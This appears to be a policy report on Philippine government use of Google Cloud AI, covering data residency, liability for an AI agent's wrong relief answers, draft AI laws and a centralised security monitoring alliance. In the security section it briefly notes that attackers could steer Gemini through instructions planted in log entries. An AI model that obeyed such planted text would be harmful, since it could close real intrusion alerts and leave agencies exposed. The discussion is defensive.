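The risk shouldn't be exaggerated. Daskal, a former White House official, argues that people wrongly describe the CLOUD Act as a new surveillance power, since it didn't change the legal standards or process for compelling data. US law also bars cloud providers from giving certain stored data to anyone, including the US government, unless an exception applies. A president can't remove that protection by executive order, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Executive Orders Cannot Override Statutory Protections for Government Access to User Data*.

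American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, to get the contents of files. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, says the CLOUD Act is meant to help investigate serious crime, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Investigators are very unlikely to be interested in an ordinary permit application.

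These limits are less reassuring for a brief on trade negotiations, which would be more useful to an intelligence agency than to a prosecutor. A separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, governs much US intelligence gathering and allows agencies to target foreign governments. An agency might also try to break into a Philippine company's server, so avoiding American providers wouldn't remove the risk.

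The Philippines also lacks an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. According to Daskal, only the United Kingdom and Australia have one. These agreements let foreign investigators request certain data directly from American companies. Salgado (2025) told Congress in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* that US "blocking statutes" otherwise restrict this. Without an agreement, Philippine investigators generally have to use slower requests between governments. Google would also have a weaker basis for challenging a US demand that conflicts with Philippine law, because the Act's special procedure for such challenges covers only countries with an agreement.

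Encryption can protect data better than storage location can, depending on who holds the key. Google can decrypt the data and comply with a warrant if it has the key. If the agency alone has it, Google can hand over only unreadable text, and investigators would have to approach the agency. EO 119 requires encryption for data on cloud platforms but doesn't specify who must hold the keys, so the committee should address this in its guidelines.

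This protection works much better for an archive than for an AI app. Gemini has to read a file to summarise it, so the agency must let Google's systems decrypt the file when the app indexes it or answers a question. This leaves readable text on Google's machines for at least a short time. The agency can log each use of the key and withdraw it later, but it can't take back what Google has already handed over. An agency that can't accept any risk of a foreign court obtaining a file should keep that file out of Google's cloud and use a model on its own machines.

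### The dispute over local storage

Supporters of a stricter rule want the government to keep all its data in the Philippines. *Reclaiming our digital sovereignty* (2025), an opinion column in the Manila Bulletin, called for backups to be kept there too, and suggested that Amazon, Microsoft and Google build "sovereign cloud" facilities that operate entirely under local law. With local storage, Philippine inspectors can visit the data center, and offices are more likely to keep access to their files if an international cable breaks.

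Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, although the column cited it as a country that keeps all its data on national servers. The two countries agreed to treat the data centre much like an embassy, so that Estonia could keep governing if it lost control of its territory or systems. The Philippines has a similar reason to keep a distant backup, because one earthquake or typhoon could damage several local data centres. EO 119 would allow a backup abroad in an embassy or another place under Philippine jurisdiction.

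Some supporters also expect local storage to bring investment. Jimmy Go, chief executive of the technology distributor VST ECS Philippines, urged Congress to pass a data sovereignty law. He argued, Newsbytes.PH reported in October 2025, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were investing in Indonesia, Vietnam and China because those countries had such laws. These are large or fast-growing markets, so the companies might have invested without the laws.

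Local telecommunications companies also stand to gain. Globe Telecom called the order a significant step for cybersecurity in *Globe Backs EO 119* (2026). A week later, Newsbytes.PH's *PLDT, Globe see data center demand rising under EO 119* (2026) reported that Globe and its rival PLDT were positioning their data centres and cloud services to serve government agencies.

American business groups campaigned against earlier proposals. On 21 October 2025, several associations complained to the Philippine ambassador in Washington that officials were pursuing broad rules requiring local data storage without the required public consultation and risk analysis (CCIA, *Multi Association Letter to Ambassador of the Philipppines*, 2025).

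Nine days later, the US Council for International Business sent its own objections to the US trade representative. According to Manila Bulletin's *US firms raise alarm over Philippine data localization plan* (2025), the Council said a draft order would require local storage in several sectors and shut American cloud companies out of three of the four tiers of government data. It warned that a restrictive policy could reduce Philippine GDP by up to 1.7%. It also predicted, without giving a basis, that local conglomerates, telecommunications companies and Chinese cloud providers would benefit most.

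The 1.7% figure is a poor guide to the order Marcos signed, because the Council was objecting to rules that would have affected much of the economy. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data Privacy and Cybersecurity Laws* also describes an earlier draft that covered private companies with certain links to government. EO 119 does not cover commercial data, and it applies to private companies only when they handle government data on an agency's behalf. It restricts where agencies keep sensitive data, but not the nationality of the company storing it.

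The US-ASEAN Business Council said it had lobbied on the issue since 2023 and that the final order reflected many of its principles. The council has an interest in claiming credit, but the final text is clearly closer than the draft to what lobbyists wanted. If the Council for International Business described the draft correctly, Google could have served only one of the four tiers, and many of the office files that make Gemini Enterprise useful would probably have been off limits.

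DICT describes the change differently. *Government updates 60-year-old data policy for the cloud and AI era* (Castillo, 2026) reported that the previous rules generally required all government data to stay in the country, so EO 119 loosened them. Digital Edge instead calls the order the country's first explicit residency framework for government data. Agencies were already using Google and Microsoft software before 2026, so any older rule can't have been very strict in practice. EO 119 may be the first storage rule those agencies actually have to follow.

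Others favour a middle course. John Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, accepts that governments use local storage to improve security and avoid depending on foreign providers, but warns that inflexible rules can have the opposite effect. The UP College of Law's *State Borders Extend to a Chip, a Cloud, and a Tax Rule* recommends "strategic openness", in which the Philippines stays open to foreign technology companies while improving its ability to manage cybersecurity risks.

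EO 119 is close to that approach, and it seems the better policy for most office records. The people named in a permit application are probably at greater risk from a carelessly shared folder or a poorly maintained local server than from an American warrant. Requiring every agency to store such files in the Philippines would do little to prevent careless sharing or poor maintenance, and it could push small offices onto servers they can't afford to secure.

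## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

A government agency is responsible for its own decisions, even when an AI agent supplied the wrong reason for one. The official who relied on the agent can face discipline, but Google would probably owe the affected family nothing. No Philippine statute deals specifically with AI in government, so the family would have to rely on general laws about privacy, red tape and official misconduct, which are poorly suited to a chatbot's wrong answer.

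### The rules in June 2026

When DICT and Google Cloud announced their programme, no law or executive order put a single body in charge of AI. The *Inquirer* article "Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?", by three researchers, found the work scattered across departments. The Department of Science and Technology led the national AI strategy, the education department had guidelines for schools, and DICT and the Civil Service Commission, the government's central personnel agency, had worked on rules for AI in public offices. ASEAN had published guides to AI ethics in 2024 and generative AI in 2025, but its members don't have to follow them.

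General law still applied, so an official who used a chatbot had the same duty to get a decision right as one who asked a colleague. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the National Privacy Commission had also issued an advisory on how the Data Privacy Act applies to AI systems, covering transparency, fairness and people's rights over their data. But agencies had no AI-specific legal duty to test an agent before the public used it, or to tell people how to challenge its answers.

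The House of Representatives' think tank had suggested that the president regulate AI by executive order, with a government-wide council, until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation*.

### What EO 131 changed

Marcos did much of this on 12 November 2026, when he signed EO 131. The order adopted a national AI governance framework and created the National Artificial Intelligence Council, which reports directly to him. Newsbytes.PH reported that the Executive Secretary, the president's most senior aide, chairs the council and the secretary of the Department of Economy, Planning, and Development (DEPDev) is vice chair.

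The framework's four areas are ethical principles, standards (with checks that systems meet them), policy tools matched to the level of risk, and the resources to implement the other three. Under risk-based rules, an agent that screens relief claims would normally face stricter requirements than one that formats memos.

The Executive Secretary is a sensible choice of chair, because the office doesn't share DICT's conflict of interest over EO 119, the order on data storage. The Executive Secretary can also settle a dispute between two departments, but has little time for the details of a chatbot.

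An executive order binds the departments because the president controls them. It can't create a new crime or a new right to sue, because only Congress can do that. The president supervises local governments but doesn't control them, so the order might not directly bind the municipal welfare offices that do much of the relief work.

Within the departments, most of the framework will probably serve as guidance until the council or a ministry turns it into specific instructions. Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming* reported in September that Marcos had recommended changes to make the draft "more workable and flexible", and that the science department and DICT would continue running AI programmes. The Palace's press officer, Claire Castro, said the order aims to ensure that the country uses AI responsibly, safely and ethically, with enough safeguards to keep the public's trust (Docot,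 2026, *Castro*). This is a statement of purpose, so an official can't break it as they could a rule.

It is less clear what happens to systems already running, such as eGovAI. According to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026), the council is to supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives. That power is broad enough to include the Google programme, but it doesn't by itself require agencies to retest agents that already answer the public. The council doesn't appear to have ordered any such tests by early December. A useful first step would be a public list of every agent that answers citizens or helps staff decide on benefits.

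### A family is wrongly refused relief

Suppose a typhoon wrecks a family's rented house. The mother asks an agent in eGovPH whether they can get cash aid, and it replies that only homeowners qualify. That was the rule after the previous typhoon, but the social welfare department has since extended the aid to tenants. She goes to the town hall anyway, where the welfare officer asks the office's app the same question, gets the same answer and sends her home.

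If both agents search the same outdated notice, the second answer adds nothing to the first, even though the officer believes he has checked. This could easily happen, since DICT can build one agent and offer it to both citizens and clerks. The officer could have properly checked the answer by calling the social welfare department.

The officer's duty is to apply the current rule. Under civil service rules, carelessness can count as simple neglect of duty, which usually means suspension, or as gross neglect, which can mean dismissal. He might argue that he was entitled to trust a tool his employer gave him. In *Arias v. Sandiganbayan* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that heads of offices must rely to a reasonable extent on their subordinates. A court might extend that reasoning to software, or it might decide that an agent is not a subordinate because nobody can discipline it. If the town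 told staff to use the app and gave them no other source, punishing the officer would be unfair and would teach his colleagues to hide their mistakes.

The town's duty is clearer. The Ease of Doing Business Act of 2018 requires a government office that denies an application to state in writing the grounds for the denial and the name of the person who made it. The Act also treats the denial as cleared by the office's highest authority. The Act probably covers relief claims, and under it an office can't name an AI agent as the decision-maker.

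But the mother never filed an application. The agent discouraged her and the officer sent her away, so the town has no denial to explain. If she had believed the agent and stayed at home, nobody in government would know she had lost anything. This seems to be the most serious gap, because most of the law on official decisions assumes that someone made a decision.

Compensation is also a problem. The Philippine state can't be sued without its consent. Local governments have less protection, and the Civil Code allows people to claim damages from a public servant who neglects a duty without just cause. But a family that has just lost its belongings is unlikely to sue over a few thousand pesos.

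In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Philippine agency is in a stronger position than an airline because Philippine courts generally hold that officials' mistakes don't bind the state. If an AI agent told a family that the deadline for a claim was a week later than it was, the agency could still refuse the late claim.

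DICT operates eGovPH, so it should answer for which documents the agent searches and how quickly it removes old ones. The social welfare department has to tell DICT when a rule changes. If the department changes the rule on Monday and DICT updates the agent on Friday, each can blame the other for what the agent told the mother on Wednesday. A written agreement could name the person who makes each update and set a time limit in hours. DICT doesn't appear to have published such an agreement.

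Google is the party least directly answerable to the family, which has no contract with Google, PS-DBM or the reseller that supplied the town's licences. Under the Data Privacy Act, the agency remains accountable for personal data that Google handles on its behalf, and EO 119 covers the safe storage of data, not the accuracy of answers. Cloud contracts also tend to cap the supplier's liability and include a warning that a model's output may be wrong.

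The family could still sue Google for negligence. It would probably lose, because a model that accurately summarises an outdated notice has done what Google sold it to do. The case would be stronger if Google had known that its search tool was returning deleted documents and had not fixed it.

### What the Data Privacy Act offers

The Act lets people ask an agency for information about automated processes that will be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them. Its implementing rules bar decisions with legal effects from being based solely on automated processing, unless the person consents.

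Whether the Philippine rules apply depends on the word "solely". The welfare officer took part, so the town can say that a person made the decision, even if he spent ten seconds on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, and held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The National Privacy Commission could read the Philippine rules the same way, but EU judgments don't bind it.

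Consent is weak protection here too, because an app could ask for it in its terms of use, and a family that needs money for a roof will probably tap "agree".

The Act also lets people dispute errors in their personal data and claim compensation for harm from inaccurate data. This would help if the agent had confused the family with another one, but here it got the relief rule wrong, not the facts about the family. A lawyer might argue that "not eligible" is inaccurate personal data once it is in the family's file. If the mother asked only whether tenants qualify, without giving her name, there may be no file to correct.

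### Where could the family complain?

| Route | What it can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The office that turned the family away | Correct the mistake and pay the aid | The officer may ask the same agent again |
| 8888, the government's complaints hotline | Send the complaint to the agency, which has 72 hours to act | The agency can reply without changing its answer |
| Anti-Red Tape Authority | Pursue an office that gives no written reasons | Deals mainly with procedure, not with who qualifies |
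| Civil Service Commission or the Ombudsman | Discipline the official | Pays the family nothing |
| National Privacy Commission | Order corrections and award compensation | Covers only personal data, and the family normally has to write to the agency first and give it 15 days |
| Courts | Overturn a decision or award damages | Slow and expensive |

Going back to the office is the option most likely to work, preferably with a written application, so that any refusal has to be in writing. But each route takes time, and a relief programme may close its list before the complaint succeeds.

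The family also needs proof of what the agent said, which it may not have after a voice conversation. DICT could attach a reference number to every answer and keep the question, the answer and the documents it was based on for, say, a year. An official could then quickly see that the agent used last year's notice, and DICT could find everyone else who got the same answer. But DICT would have to protect a large store of conversations about people's money and health.

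### Do officials catch an agent's mistakes?

In September 2026 the DEPDev secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, told a forum on monitoring public programmes that the government's task was "not to surrender judgment to automation". Lopez (2026) reported in *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov’t* that Balisacan thought AI could help agencies process information and spot problems in their projects, but warned that it may repeat or amplify errors and biases in its training data. He wanted staff to understand how the automated process works, check the basis for its output and stay responsible for the decision. As DEPDev secretary, he is now also vice-chair of the AI council, so his view should have some influence.

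This is good advice, but experiments suggest that people find it hard to follow. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, though the radiologists could check each one against the scan. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

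Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a milder version of the same result in office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), they gave business consultants a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with AI.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually careful. The experiments also don't show that officials would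 catch bad advice from either source.

All these experiments are several years old, and current models make fewer mistakes. That helps most families, but it may make the reviewing officer worse at catching the mistakes that remain, because an officer who sees one error in 200 answers, rather than one in five, has good reason to stop looking.

Review also takes time that a relief office doesn't have. Suppose a province gets 10,000 claims after a typhoon, and an agent recommends refusing 2,000 of them, 300 wrongly. Checking every claim for five minutes would take about 830 hours. Checking only the refusals would take about 170 hours, roughly a week for four people. If the reviewers caught half the wrong refusals, 150 families would still lose their aid. Checking only refusals would also miss wrong approvals, which waste public money, but it is more urgent to get aid to households without a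 roof.

The way an agency organises the review should affect how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by deciding for themselves before seeing its answer, though participants liked those versions least. An agency could also slip some claims with known errors into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught only three out of ten, the agency would know that its safeguard isn't working.

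Agencies also have a self-interested reason to like human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that such policies can help justify faulty systems and shift blame from the people who chose the software to the staff who use it. In the example, that blame could easily fall on the welfare officer. Balisacan's demand that staff stay responsible is fair only if they have time to check the agent's work, a reliable source to check it against and permission to overrule the agent.

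### A binding law or flexible guidance?

The researchers in the Inquirer counted at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions in the two chambers of Congress. The following are the most relevant to who answers for an agent's mistake.

| Bill | What it would create | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| House substitute bill, the AI Development and Regulation Act | An AI commission and rights to an explanation and human review | In a technical working group, which held its second meeting on 13 July 2026 |
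| House Bill 2827 | An AI bill of rights and oversight bodies | Pending |
| House Bill 3195 | An AI bill of rights and a council on AI | Pending |
| House Bill 13 | A council on AI | Pending since July 2025 |
| House Bills 57 and 7627 | A national AI code and a bureau under DICT | Pending, 7627 in the House ICT committee |
| House Bill 9582 | An AI authority under the science department | Under consideration for the substitute bill |
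| Senate Bill 852 | A council on AI and an AI bill of rights | Pending in the committee on sustainable development and innovation |
| Senate Bill 25 | Rules for developing and using AI | Under deliberation since July 2025 |

The House is trying to merge its bills into the substitute bill. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* records the July meeting, which seems to be the latest published step. Senate Bill 852 would explicitly prohibit AI from discriminating by sex, gender identity or socioeconomic status, according to Menon in *Regulating Risk*.

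House Bills 2827 and 3195 list five rights: to know, to a remedy, to protection from unsafe systems, to privacy and to freedom from algorithmic discrimination. The mother in the example would mainly need the right to a remedy. Tsuyoshi Horibata, Terry Ridon and two members of the Villafuerte family sponsored House Bill 2827 (Manila Bulletin, 2026).

In *From principles to practice*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) call these rights "the right commitments" but doubt that listing them is enough. They note that the Philippines has a long tradition of well-written laws that nobody enforces, and argue that similar efforts in Canada and the United States failed to gain traction because rights alone don't settle who enforces them and how.

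The substitute bill partly answers this question. *Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would entitle people to know that a decision was automated, get an explanation a layperson can understand, contest the decision and have a human review it. The bill presumes that AI used in social welfare is high-risk, so these systems would have to be registered and assessed before use. It would also divide responsibility among everyone in the supply chain according to their role, so DICT and Google could no longer leave the whole problem with the town. Penalties would include fines of ₱100,000 to ₱10 million and prison terms of six months to 12 years.

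The bill might still not cover the family's case. If the right to an explanation applies only to an "automated decision", an agency could argue that the agent merely gave information and the officer decided, just as it could under the Data Privacy Act. The proposed commission would also be attached to DICT for administration and budget, though it would work autonomously. Florano and colleagues recommend reconsidering this, and rightly, since the commission would have to regulate DICT's own agents. They also want the bill to specify the competence and resources of the people who oversee AI, as the experiments on human review would suggest.

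The Commission on Human Rights' *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation* makes the broadest case for legislation. It proposes a single "mother bill" that requires human rights impact assessments before use and sets up an independent oversight body. A statute could bind local governments and give people a remedy in court, and it would survive a change of president. An executive order can't reliably do any of this because the next president can revoke it.

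Supporters of flexible guidance worry that Congress will regulate the wrong things. The Inquirer opinion piece *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* argues that most House bills copy the EU's AI Act and focus on companies that build models, although the Philippines mostly uses models built elsewhere. The researchers who surveyed the rules in June also warned against a "monolithic law" and thought coordination and trained staff were more urgent. Singapore relies largely on strategies and model frameworks, but it has a far more capable civil service to apply them. Vietnam's comprehensive law took effect only in March 2026, so it is too early to say which approach protects people better.

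The criticism of copying the EU is convincing, but it is a reason to write a different law, not to go without one. A tenant in a small town would benefit from a requirement that every office answer in writing, a right to have her claim reviewed by a person who hasn't seen the AI agent's answer, and extra time to apply when a government agent has misinformed her. Limits on how much computing power a company may use to train a model would not help her.

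The government could do some of this without Congress. The social welfare department could write the extra time into the guidelines for its next relief programme and tell local offices to accept a late claim from anyone who can show the agent's wrong answer.

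## What does the cyber defence alliance do?

The alliance brings together security records from many government agencies at the National Security Operations Center (NSOC), where analysts use Google Cloud's Cybershield to spot intruders that an agency's own staff have missed. The idea is sound, but DICT has published no evidence that the alliance catches intruders sooner. The hackers themselves announced the most serious known case since June, a break-in at the Department of Migrant Workers (DMW).

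### One suspicious login

A security operations centre is a team that watches computer systems for signs of attack, usually around the clock. It works mainly from logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and opened files.

Suppose someone signs in to a records clerk's account from Romania at 2 a.m., three hours after she last checked her email in Quezon City. Her agency's sign-in system logs the account, time, device and network address, and a small program forwards a copy to the NSOC. Google's software there converts logs from different products into one format so analysts can search them together. If the agency never switched on logging for the sign-in system, or forwards only its website's logs, the NSOC has no record of the sign-in to analyse.

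The software then checks the login against detection rules. One common rule flags an account that logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Cybershield's threat intelligence adds lists of network addresses, malicious files and methods that known attackers use. Much of this intelligence comes from Mandiant, a firm Google bought in 2022 that investigates break-ins for clients around the world. If the Romanian address appeared in another break-in last week, the alert becomes much more urgent.

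Leaked passwords are another clue. The Philippine government has joined the public-sector service of Have I Been Pwned, a website that collects data from breaches. Troy Hunt, who runs it, explains in *Welcoming the Philippine Government to Have I Been Pwned* that national cyber teams can check government domains for exposed accounts and get alerts about new ones. DICT could therefore learn that the clerk's password was already circulating, perhaps because she had reused it on a shopping site.

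The next step is triage, in which an analyst decides which alerts deserve attention. This is hard because there are so many alerts. If 200,000 public servants sign in five times a day and a rule wrongly flags one login in a thousand, the NSOC gets 1,000 false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, 21 analysts would spend their whole shift dismissing them.

Gemini is probably most useful here. In Google's security software, it can summarise an alert, turn an analyst's plain-language question into a log search and suggest what to check next. If it could safely close 90% of the false alarms, two or three analysts could handle the rest. But it would sometimes close an alert about a real attack. If 40 intrusions a year each raised a single alert and Gemini wrongly closed 5% of those alerts, it would miss two intrusions. An attacker could also try to steer the model by planting instructions in part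 of a log entry, such as a made-up username. Google Cloud mentions "Gemini-assisted security operations" but doesn't specify whether Gemini may close an alert on its own.

Suppose the analyst finds that the same address tried accounts at four other agencies that night. No single agency could have seen this, which is the best argument for having the alliance. The next step is to find out what the intruder did after signing in. The logs might show that the intruder opened 3,000 files or tried to reach the domain controller, the server that checks passwords and permissions across a Windows network. Mandiant's specialists can help with difficult questions, such as whether the intruder left a second way in.

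To respond, somebody has to lock the account, end its open sessions and disconnect any infected computer. Locking an account takes a minute or two, but the person authorised to do it may be hard to reach at night.

### Who can act on an agency's systems?

In most cases, an agency would probably lock its own accounts. DICT and Google Cloud promised "centralized monitoring" and a more coordinated response, but they didn't say that the NSOC could lock an account in another department.

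Francisco Ashley Acedillo, who has presented findings on Chinese hacking for the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency, describes an arrangement with little central power. In *DICT, Hello?* (2026), he compares DICT's emergency response team to an outside consultant who arrives after an attack and depends on the victim agency for logs and a contact person. Acedillo is a harsh critic and relies partly on the hackers' own claims. DICT may also have capabilities it keeps quiet for good reason. But his account fits what DICT officials have said. In July 2024 an undersecretary, Jeffrey Ian Dy, blamed the country's weaknesses on the lack of a comprehensive cybersecurity law and of mandatory reporting, according to *Cybersecurity a 'team effort,' DICT says after hack attack on DMW* (2024).

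DICT can still issue urgent instructions. After the September attacks, DICT and the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center told agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to assess their risks and take protective measures within 24 hours (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, CICC order 24-hour cyber checks after attacks on gov’t websites* (2026)). An agency without a good security team could do little more in that time than change its passwords.

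House Bill 9605 would settle the question of authority by creating a National Cybersecurity Agency under the Office of the President, with power to compel agencies to act. The new agency would also take over the staff, records and funding of DICT's Cybersecurity Bureau, which set up the alliance. The House approved the bill on second reading on 28 July (Newsbytes.PH's *Bill creating National Cybersecurity Agency clears 2nd reading* (2026)), but it doesn't appear to have become law by early December. Two days after the Google announcement, the law firm Geronimo Law had also called for consolidation, arguing that overlapping agencies duplicate work and slow the response to incidents (Newsbytes.PH's *Study* (2026)).

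Giving the NSOC more central power is risky because its analysts may not know what an account is used for. If an account that behaves strangely also runs the payroll, locking it could leave thousands of people unpaid. A sensible compromise is for each agency to agree in advance on what the NSOC may do without asking, which needs no new law. For instance, an agency could let the NSOC lock an ordinary user's account but not shut down a server.

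### Did the alliance reach 90 agencies?

Neither DICT nor Google Cloud appears to have confirmed that the target of 90 agencies was met. Five months after the deadline, the last published count is still the 56 agencies in the June announcement.

The count also doesn't show how many systems send logs to the NSOC, because it covers agencies whose security teams have joined and received training. An agency could have four trained employees and forward nothing from its most important database. Acedillo suggests two better measures, the average time to detect an intruder and the share of agencies under central monitoring. Counting systems as well as agencies would also help. Even 90 agencies would leave out most of the government, because the Philippines has about 1,700 provinces, cities and municipalities.

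DICT had already started a central monitoring platform in the late 2010s, under acting secretary Eliseo Rio Jr. Its first phase covered ten agencies, including the Office of the President and the defence department (PTV News' *DICT unveils national cyber intelligence platform*). If all 56 agencies were sending useful logs by June, that would be a big improvement on ten.

The ASEAN summits that the system was protecting ran until November, and there appear to be no public reports of a successful attack on the summits' own systems. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence that the alliance works, because no one has published a count of the attacks it stopped.

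On 15 November, journalists at the summit's media centre lost their Wi-Fi for several minutes, and it stayed slow afterwards. De Claro, the DICT secretary, blamed extra security checks on their devices, which followed a Microsoft failure in the United States that had halted flights, according to Esquierda (2026), in *WiFi sa ASEAN IMC pumalya dahil sa dagdag-cybersecurity*. He also said DICT was evaluating a possible threat to government websites from opponents of the summit's ₱22.9 billion budget and of Donald Trump's visit. Lino Cayetano, the acting communications secretary, said there was no particular threat. Slow Wi-Fi is a minor inconvenience when the aim is to secure a summit, but DICT would have trouble imposing the same checks on every government office.

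### Breaches at Philippine agencies

The government had good reason to want help. On 22 September 2023, attackers hit PhilHealth, the state health insurer, with Medusa ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The Commission on Human Rights said the attackers compromised names, addresses and social security numbers, and it considers the breach the country's largest since the 2016 leak of voter records. The privacy regulator later analysed more than 600 gigabytes of leaked PhilHealth data. That October, the Philippine Statistics Authority was investigating a separate attack on its household monitoring system, but said the national ID system was unaffected (BusinessWorld's *PSA cyberattack being probed* (2023)).

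Medusa also hit the Department of Migrant Workers (DMW), which handles the records of Filipinos who work abroad. In July 2024 the department took its online services down after an attack but said no worker databases were affected (Mangaluz, 2024, *DMW suffers cyber attack; online OFW services put on hold*).

Foreign governments pose a different kind of threat because their spies try to stay hidden. Acedillo reported 79 China-related cyber activities against government agencies between April 2024 and January 2025, according to GMA News. The targets included DICT and the departments of foreign affairs, budget and justice. "Activities" is a broad term, so these were not necessarily all successful break-ins.

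In the two weeks before the Google announcement, hackers defaced the websites of the Senate, the House of Representatives and the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) with anti-corruption messages. All three attacks happened within a week (Robles and Robles, 2026, *Wave of Philippine government website hacks raises alarms over security, investor trust*). DICT said the House attack exposed no confidential information (Magsaysay, 2026, *DICT*). The attacks embarrassed the government but seem to have done little lasting damage.

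The September break-in at DMW was much worse, if the hackers' account is true. The group HappyGoLuckyPH, which had also put its name on the NBI defacement, said it had been in the department's network for more than a month and had taken over a domain controller. It also claimed access to contracts, legal files and database backups, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Hackers claim access to DMW network as DICT probes gov’t cyberattacks* (2026). DICT confirmed only unauthorised access to the department's website.

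In October, a security research firm found signs that somebody had copied nearly 69 gigabytes of database backups linked to the government's overseas employment systems, and the privacy regulator opened an investigation (Newsbytes.PH's *NPC probes alleged theft of 68GB of DMW-linked database backups* (2026)). This outside evidence doesn't prove every claim the group made, but it makes it hard to believe that the incident was only a website defacement.

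DICT hasn't said publicly whether DMW belonged to the alliance. If it didn't, the alliance had left out an agency with sensitive files on overseas workers and a history of ransomware attacks. If it did, either the NSOC wasn't receiving the right logs or its analysts missed the intruder. The hackers may have exaggerated when they claimed a month of access, but DICT could clear this up by publishing a short timeline.

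Ten agencies, including the tax bureau, the Coast Guard and DICT itself, had notified the regulator of breaches by 10 November, according to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC confirms data breach reports from 10 gov’t agencies* (2026). A notification can concern a small leak, and agencies that report promptly are complying with the law.

The number of blocked attacks is less informative than it looks. In November the NBI said its own IT team had stopped 47,000 attempts to breach its servers, according to the Daily Tribune. An automated tool can try thousands of passwords in a few minutes, so a handful of attackers could have made all 47,000 attempts.

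### Attackers now use AI too

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to better ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026).

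Neither warning was specifically about the Philippines, but Philippine agencies use much the same software as everyone else. Nobody seems to have shown that AI played a part in the DMW break-in. *Kaspersky warns AI-driven attacks are outpacing threat detection* (Quiambao, 2026) reports the Russian security company's warning that AI lets attackers work faster while gaps in monitoring leave some threats undetected for months or years. Kaspersky sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this message, though the British centre also found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

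Faster attacks strengthen the case for the alliance. An intruder with an AI agent might use the clerk's stolen password to reach the agency's backups before she gets to work, which leaves little time for a phone call and a formal request for logs. An agent can also try the same trick on dozens of agencies in one night, a pattern that a central team is best placed to notice.

But the British centre also said the attacks weren't new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. For the clerk's agency, this would mean requiring a second proof of identity at login, installing updates and removing old accounts. Most of these steps cost little, and they work whether or not the NSOC is monitoring the agency. Protecting administrators' accounts with more than a password should come before joining the alliance.

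### Does central monitoring catch intruders sooner?

There is surprisingly little independent evidence. No national centre that uses Cybershield appears to have published its detection times before and after adopting it.

*M-Trends 2025*, a report by Google's Mandiant, put the median time that an intruder went undetected at 11 days in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. The month that HappyGoLuckyPH claimed would be nearly three times the 2024 median. The figures cover only cases Mandiant investigated, and part of the fall is due to the spread of ransomware gangs, which announce themselves when they want to be paid, rather than to better defence. In 57% of the 2024 cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from somebody outside the organisation.

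A central monitoring system can collect a lot of data and still miss a careful spy. The US government already had one, EINSTEIN, to monitor traffic at federal agencies when Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020. The spies got into nine agencies, and EINSTEIN missed them for months because it mainly checked for known methods. FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the campaign in December after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The discovery is good evidence for Mandiant's skill and for taking odd logins seriously.

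The best evidence on AI-assisted triage comes from Microsoft, which, like Google, sells it. Three of its researchers found in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) that organisations resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's AI security assistant. They acknowledged that they couldn't establish that the assistant caused the improvement. The study measured how long staff took to resolve known incidents, so it doesn't show that AI finds hidden intruders sooner.

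The alliance probably helps, particularly at agencies where nobody was reading the logs before. A small office gains a lot from having anyone check a 2 a.m. login. It should help much less at an agency that already has a good security team.

DICT could find out with a drill. It could hire testers to sign in with borrowed accounts at 20 agencies on different nights, without warning the NSOC's analysts, and record how long it took to raise an alert and lock each account. Publishing only the median times would give attackers little help. If half the logins went unnoticed, DICT would also learn which agencies weren't sending the right logs.

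### One store of logs and one supplier

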